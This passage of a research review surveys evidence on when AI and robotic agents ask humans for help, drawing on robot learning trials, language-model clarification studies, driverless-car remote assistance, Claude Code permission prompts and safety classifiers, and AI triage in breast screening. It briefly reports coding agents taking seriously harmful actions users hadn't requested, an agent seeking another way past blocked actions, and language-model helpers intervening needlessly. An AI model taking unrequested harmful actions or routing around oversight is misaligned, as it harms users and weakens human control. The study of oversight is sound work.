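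The score is the reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls. The penalty ranges up to the expert's average reward per step, so at the highest penalty, handing over the whole task scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues average the results over several penalty sizes.

The learner can't practise with the expert, so Danesh and colleagues set its thresholds through a rehearsal on the training tasks. In the rehearsal, a deliberately weakened copy of the learner stands in for the learner, and the learner itself takes the expert's role. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the rehearsal resemble the test closely enough, so a real deployment might be harder to prepare for.

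Of the 23 methods compared, none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in rehearsal, was among the more successful methods. Rules based on the learner's confidence in its action beat Deep SVDD, a dedicated novelty detector, in 10 environments. Deep SVDD learns to place familiar inputs close together and flags those that fall too far from the centre, so it is one of the practical methods most similar to the distance rule.

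Danesh and colleagues showed that better rules exist by training a handover rule on the test tasks themselves, with access to the expert. Performance improved substantially in 10 environments. The rule usually worked better when it used the raw state than when it used only the learner's internal signals, so a learner's own uncertainty may be a poor guide to when it needs help.

The good results for random asking depend partly on how the benchmark counts mistakes. A learner that hands over a random tenth of its steps gains some of the expert's advantage and incurs a tenth of the penalty for handing over every step. That tradeoff may be reasonable when the score is an average, but it would be terrible if a single unsupervised step could be fatal.

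### How good is the adviser?

The experts in YRC-Bench are reliable, but the agent in *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) doesn't know how good its adviser is and has to find out by asking. In one test, the agent chases a target through a grid without always knowing where the target is, and asking for a suggestion uses up a turn.

The quality of the advice depends on a number, λ. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser with λ = 0 picks one at random, one with λ = 1 suggests the best action 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always does. The table compares an agent that estimates λ as it goes with one that assumes λ = 5. Without advice, the average score is −10.8, and scores closer to zero are better.

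| Adviser's true λ | Requests per chase, learning agent | Score, learning agent | Requests per chase, trusting agent | Score, trusting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.3 | −11.3 | 21.6 | −15.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | −11.0 | 9.2 | −11.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −9.1 | 5.7 | −9.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −7.4 | 3.5 | −7.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | −7.1 | 3.2 | −7.1 |

The trusting agent asks most when the advice is worthless, because bad advice prolongs the chase and leaves the agent no less uncertain. The learning agent soon stops asking a random adviser. It asks a mediocre adviser more often than a good one, and does slightly worse with the mediocre adviser than if it had never asked. A high query count can therefore result from poor answers rather than an unfamiliar task.

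In another test, each request carried a one-point penalty, and the learning agent never asked for help, even when the adviser was excellent. It initially doubted the adviser too much to risk the penalty, so it never learned how good the advice was. With the best adviser, the trusting agent asked 2.7 times per round and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent without advice.

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried an agent that allows for a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's quality has changed. It adjusted faster when the advice got worse, as a tired supervisor's might. But it asked a permanently random adviser for help 5.8 times per chase instead of 0.3, because it kept checking whether the advice had improved.

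### Language models with a limited number of questions

Software agents based on language models ask people what they want more often than which action is right. These questions differ from queries to a trusted policy but make a similar demand on people's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. Another language model played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

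Without a limit on questions, the agents asked 2.8 per session and earned 49.4 points out of 100. The researchers then capped the questions. They also calculated an attention cost, in which each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
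|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

An agent limited to one question keeps 86% of its reward. However, these figures imply that the agents would earn about 35 points without asking anything, so the limit removes half of what questions can add. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on supervisors' attention by only 16%.

Agents that ask more questions also don't necessarily gain more from them. When they could ask without limit on telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Having the agent check each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced the attention its questions required by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. Without that record, the check removed useful questions as well as useless ones.

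Two annotators also compared pairs of conversations. They found the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of their answers. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they chose the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of the answers that expressed a preference. The annotators only read the conversations, so their ratings measure a customer's experience indirectly, but they suggest that counting queries alone misses much of the burden.

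### Missed requests and needless ones

A learner can fail to ask for help when it needs it, or ask when it doesn't. Danesh and colleagues compare methods by total reward, which combines the effects of both errors. A few other experiments allow at least a rough estimate of how often learners fail to ask when they need help.

In the cloth-folding trials, Hoque and colleagues recorded cases in which the robot didn't ask for help even though its action differed greatly from the supervisor's. This caused three failures in ten trials with SafeDAgger and two in ten with LazyDAgger, which had no other failures.

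In the ring task, all 83 attempts succeeded when a person watched the single robot throughout training. When the robot decided when to ask for help, it failed in 12% of attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 34% with SafeDAgger and 45% with LazyDAgger. Some of these failures may have happened because the robot ran out of time, but a watching supervisor evidently judged better than the robot when to step in. This advantage disappeared when there were three robots instead of one.

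Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger's two signals, novelty and risk, separately. After training, with help available, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with novelty alone, 12 with risk alone, and all 20 with both. The distance rule in the proofs relies only on novelty, so it could miss a ring stuck on the peg in a familiar position.

Language-model agents miss much more. In the shopping tasks, customers initially left out an average of seven requirements, and even agents with no question limit learned only 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements are a bigger problem there than unnecessary questions. Their record-checking agent made this slightly worse in one respect, because it sometimes treated options on a product page as the customer's known preferences instead of asking.

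Unnecessary help is easier to measure when the helper decides whether to step in. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had language models watch a weaker model solve problems and allowed them to step in at most once. The helpers stepped in 90% of the time, on average after seeing 18% of the solution. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the weaker model would have solved correctly by itself. About one intervention in four turned a wrong answer into a right one, and one in twenty did the reverse. Helpers that saw the complete solution and whether it was correct interfered with fewer than 3% of the correct ones. In a smaller test with brain teasers, 50 human participants stepped in less often and later than the language models did. A software supervisor would therefore need its own tests for unnecessary interventions, even if it costs little to run.

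### Whether queries become rarer

The proofs predict that the query rate falls as a learner gains experience. SafeDAgger fits this pattern, since the rule-based driver controlled the car less after each round of training.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer experiment, in which simulated robots learn by trial and error and ask for a reset when they judge that they are stuck, for example after knocking an object off the table. One robot needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug, and another needed 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Most of the requests came early, and the total then levelled off.

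At each reset, the robot also asks which of its recent states were already beyond recovery. Every state after the first unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable, so the robot can ask about the middle state, discard the half whose status is now clear, and repeat. This takes about 15 answers for 25,000 steps. The mug robot needed about 1,000 such answers in total, more than ten times its number of resets, so counting only resets would greatly understate a supervisor's work.

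These robots ask for help after making a mistake, but a learner whose errors are truly irreversible must ask beforehand. Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if the robot can't leave it without help, even though a person can still pick up the object and put it back. They also warn that a robot that first encounters such states late in training may mistake them for harmless ones and go a long time without asking for help.

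Other designs can't show a decline in requests for help. ThriftyDAgger continually adjusts its thresholds to flag a fixed share of past states, so it keeps asking even as the robot improves, unless someone lowers that share. In YRC-Bench, the handover rule doesn't change during the test. The customer-service agents start each session without memory of earlier customers.

None of these studies varies the dimension of the state space or the horizon while keeping the rest of the task the same, so they don't test the exponents in the bounds. The cable robot's results also suggest that the nominal dimension is a poor guide to how often a learner needs help, since its input images each contained more than 12,000 numbers and it needed help only six times in 15 trials.

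Unlike the learner in the travel-agency simulation, the robots were also not running an algorithm from the safety proofs.

### What short tasks with resets leave out

Each attempt at the ring task lasts at most 175 steps. If the robot fails, the next attempt starts afresh, so a mistake can ruin at most one attempt. A robot that fails one attempt in ten may therefore count as successful in the laboratory but be disastrous when deployed without resets.

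The samples are also too small to rule out rare failures. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 of its attempts, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Longer deployments are even harder to test, because the proven limits on risk apply to the whole run. To show with 95% confidence that a learner has less than a 10% risk of disaster over a million decisions, researchers would need to complete about 29 runs of that length without a disaster.

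## Staffing and intervention records from deployed systems

Companies and hospitals already run systems that pass some cases to people, and these systems handle far more decisions than a laboratory could test. Some of these organizations publish how many people they employ, how often users step in, or how long an answer takes. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these systems runs an algorithm with a proved query bound, so their records cannot be used to test the theorems, but they do provide real values for some quantities that the staffing models had to assume.

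### Driverless vehicles

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In the usual arrangement, the vehicle sends a request when it meets something unusual, and a remote worker answers with information or a suggested path. The vehicle keeps control and can reject the suggestion.

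Only Waymo said how many people do this work. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. Its fleet has 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each remote worker on duty, and it drives over four million miles and gives over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is about 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride, or 1,760 minutes per 1,000 rides. This total combines the staffing formula's handling time and standby time. It also includes the team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so the time spent on advice is lower.

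A Waymo ride involves many decisions, because the car continually adjusts its speed and steering. Waymo does not publish how often a car could have asked for help, so nobody outside the company can calculate the human minutes per 1,000 decisions.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its letter, Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the car drives. It says the car sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Some requests only ask a person to check whether the car is empty or clean. These are good reasons to distrust a raw count, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, though it would avoid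 most of these problems.

The staffing figure sets only a loose limit on the number of answers. If each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 people working without a pause could give 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that the ratio of workers to cars shows that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, but the ratio is compatible with an answer every few miles or every few hundred. It rules out people driving the whole fleet remotely, since nobody can steer dozens of cars at once.

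Waymo says better software has materially reduced its requests per mile, but gives no figures. Motional reports in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6% because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. If every other kind of request had stayed as common as before, the total would have fallen by 89%. If other requests became more common, the total may have fallen much less, or risen. Motional also uses plans that its workers have reviewed as training data, so past answers can reduce future requests, as they do in the theory.

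Even a published decline in requests for help would be hard to interpret. A car may request help less often because it drives better, because its operator keeps it on easier roads, or because it fails to detect that a situation is new. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on which roads the car drives and how many mistakes it makes without requesting help.

Asking also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, so its regret was zero when measured against that worker's judgement. Waymo says, however, that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions.

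Remote driving differs from giving advice because the remote driver has to react in real time. The table shows what the companies told Markey about remote driving, including their figures for average one-way message delay.

| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | Average delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 |
| Motional | No | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
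| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but a worker can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard sets a limit for advice. The delay is a small part of the wait for advice, since Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the worker needs to look at the scene.

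If nobody answers a request for help, Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote workers are and can call in more of them, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Running fewer robotaxis reduces the number of decisions the cars face, whereas in the earlier congestion models requests keep arriving however busy the supervisors are.

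The companies also differ in how long they expect people to stay alert. Aurora's remote workers have 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the letters reports whether answer quality changes during a shift.

In some places, rules set the number of supervisors. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would need 1,000 operators instead of 70, however rarely the cars requested help. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged safety officials to investigate.

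### Coding agents

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's instructions. It can stop to ask a question, and the user can interrupt it or correct its work afterwards. Depending on the settings, the program may also require the user's permission for each command. Only the agent's own questions resemble the queries in the theory, because the learner decides when to ask them.

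*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After 46% of turns, they corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure, about 15 times as often as the agent asked a question. More questions would not have prevented all of this, since some failures only appear when the code runs. But Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance.

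The query rate depends heavily on what counts as a decision. The sessions contain 229,000 user messages and two million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command, or almost nine actions per message. A rate of 3% per turn is therefore only about 0.3% per action. (This is approximate, because the totals cover several agents and the 3% covers only Claude Code.)

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a much larger sample, 500,000 Claude Code sessions, and found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse and call the low share of questions in their data surprising. The developers they studied are early adopters working on public code, and the two studies may also have counted questions differently.

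In Anthropic's data, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It may therefore have some sense of when it is uncertain, though Anthropic cautions that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get a password or other access it needed in 12%. An agent can learn a user's preferences, but even a perfect learner would still have to ask for access it doesn't have.

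Supervision also changes as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Approvals become rarer because the user has changed a setting, and the agent may not have improved. A count of approvals would also miss the time an experienced user spends watching the agent closely.

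Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models, the tasks and the users' habits may all have changed in those months, so the cause of the drop in interventions is unclear.

Permission prompts are queries that a rule triggers, whether or not the agent is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally required approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and people eventually stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

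A low refusal rate does not prove that most commands are harmless, because users may also approve dangerous ones. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session with one clearly dangerous command planted in it, only 13.6% refused the command, and testers who had already seen many prompts did worse. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the prompts altogether by starting with permission checks switched off.

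Since August 2026, Claude Code on most individual and team plans has by default sent each action to a classifier, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is in effect the trusted policy for routine actions, with a person as backup. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw.

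Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, but less conclusively. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose between manual approval and the classifier, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

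None of these studies measures how long users take to answer, so they can't be used to calculate human minutes per 1,000 decisions. A separate Anthropic usage study reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but it doesn't separate answering questions from writing instructions, reading code or waiting. If answering a permission prompt took five seconds (another invented figure), 1,000 prompts would take 83 minutes, or almost three minutes per refusal.

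Records for office agents are more limited. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would need about eight answers per 1,000 actions, provided it could recognize them. Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the system around the agent.

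### Breast screening

Breast screening has the best data on labour, because researchers have counted and timed the readings. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan independently. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared this procedure with software-assisted reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures (HealthDay, 2026).

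The software gives each scan a risk score that determines how many radiologists read the scan. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, it sent about 90% of scans to one radiologist and the rest to two. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44.3% recorded in the trial. A radiologist still read every scan, so the query rate stayed at 100%, and only the average number of people answering each query fell.

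In interim figures for 80,033 women, listed in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, with false alarms at 1.5% in both groups. Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so a better test is the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screenings, including any that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the new procedure met the trial's standard for being no worse.

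In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) analysed 438,484 readings from Norway's national programme. The mean reading time was 41 seconds and the median was 25 seconds. They rounded up to a minute per reading to allow for work outside the recorded time. At that rate, double reading takes 2,000 minutes per 1,000 scans.

A trial in Spain went further by having no radiologist read the two-thirds of scans that the software classified as low risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the trial, in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women. The workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. However, the share of women recalled for further tests rose by 14.8%, so recall did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse. Detection and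 recall both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which produces three-dimensional images.

The table shows the change in reading time beside the change in cancers found. The minutes are calculated from the published reductions in workload, assuming that each reading takes one minute with or without the software.

| Programme | Reading minutes per 1,000 scans, without and with software | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with software | Change in recalls |
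|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI, interim) | 2,000 and 1,114 | 5.1 and 6.1 | From 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Denmark | 2,000 and 1,330 | 7.0 and 8.2 | Down by about a fifth |
| Spain | 2,000 and 728 | 6.3 and 7.3 | Up by 14.8% |

Using Norway's measured average of 41 seconds would lower all the figures in minutes by about a third. The Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and compare periods before and after the programme introduced the software, so other changes may have contributed to the differences.

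*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, estimates how many cancers the software would miss among the scans it cleared, which an increase in cancers found overall doesn't show. If the software had cleared the 70% of scans with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found at screening, or about one for every 6,700 scans cleared. In 12 of those cases, both radiologists had considered the scan at least moderately suspicious.

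Those 107 cancers directly measure what is lost by not asking. The cleared scans also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but the radiologists had missed those too, so they add nothing to regret measured against the radiologists. The software could also make up for its misses, because the 3% of scans it rated most suspicious included 344 interval cancers. Nobody knows how many of these a radiologist would have confirmed if the software had flagged them at the time.

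In Norway, if either reader sees anything suspicious in a scan, two or three radiologists discuss it, which happens in 7.2% of cases. They recall 3.2% of women for further tests. Hovda and colleagues allow 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each discussion and an hour for each recall. Per 1,000 scans, this adds 900 minutes for discussions and 1,920 for recalls to the 2,000 minutes for reading.

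If software replaced one of the two readers, it would save 1,000 of these 4,820 minutes, or 21%. At an hour per recall, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel the saving. The increase in MASAI was much smaller, and its two extra recalls per 1,000 women would use up about 120 of the 886 minutes saved. If Spain had started from Norway's recall rate, its increase in recalls would use up about 280 of the 1,272 minutes saved.

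The effect on a hospital's payroll is smaller still, because radiologists at Norway's breast centres also examine women with symptoms and do other work. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening scans takes 6.5 full-time positions nationwide, or 9% of the centres' total workload. Halving the number of readings would save only about 4.5% of the radiologists' time.

Rules limit how far the number of readings can fall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme requires two independent readers. Among the 463,094 women in that study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without. While the rule remains, software can save time in Germany only by making each reading faster or reducing the work that follows. Hovda and colleagues think Norway can replace at most one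 reader under current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act, which they understand to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. Under that interpretation, a radiologist must still read every scan, however accurate the software becomes.
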